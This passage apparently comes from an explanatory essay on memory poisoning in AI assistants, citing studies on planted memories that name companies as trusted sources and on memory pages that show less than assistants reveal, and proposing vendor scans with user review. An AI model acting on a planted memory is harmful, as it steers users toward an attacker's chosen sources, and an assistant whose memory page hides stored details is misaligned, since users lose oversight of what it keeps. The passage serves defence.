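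But the Exchange case is also strong evidence against relying on users. The server owners were organisations, many presumably with technical staff. They had a patch, a scanning tool and public government warnings, yet hundreds of shells remained a month later. A ChatGPT user with a planted memory has had no comparable help. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, most participants did not find the memory list on their own.

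The list may not show everything either. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) gave commercial assistants personal details, then compared what their memory pages displayed with what the assistants revealed when asked specific questions. In one test, the questions revealed 34.9 percentage points more of the details than ChatGPT's page did. The gap was 12.0 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. Some of the extra details may have come from old chats rather than a hidden memory, but a user trying to remove a false detail would have just as much trouble finding it.

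It would be sensible for the vendor to search for suspect memories and for the user to decide which to keep. When the vendor finds an entry that matches a known attack and contains a command, it can suspend the entry at once, show it to the user and offer to restore it. An entry that states an ordinary preference should stay active until the user decides. For example, a vendor could search for memories that call any of the 31 companies in Microsoft's study a trusted source, and ask those users whether they meant to save them.

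False alarms do much less harm when the user is asked about a suspect memory than when it is deleted. At the 2.2% error rate in the earlier calculation, a user with 32 memories would get, on average, less than one unnecessary question per search. That is a nuisance, but deleting the same entries would remove at least one genuine memory for about half of all users, if the errors were spread at random. The experiment behind the 2.2% figure contained no planted preferences, so it did not test whether such a search would find many of them.
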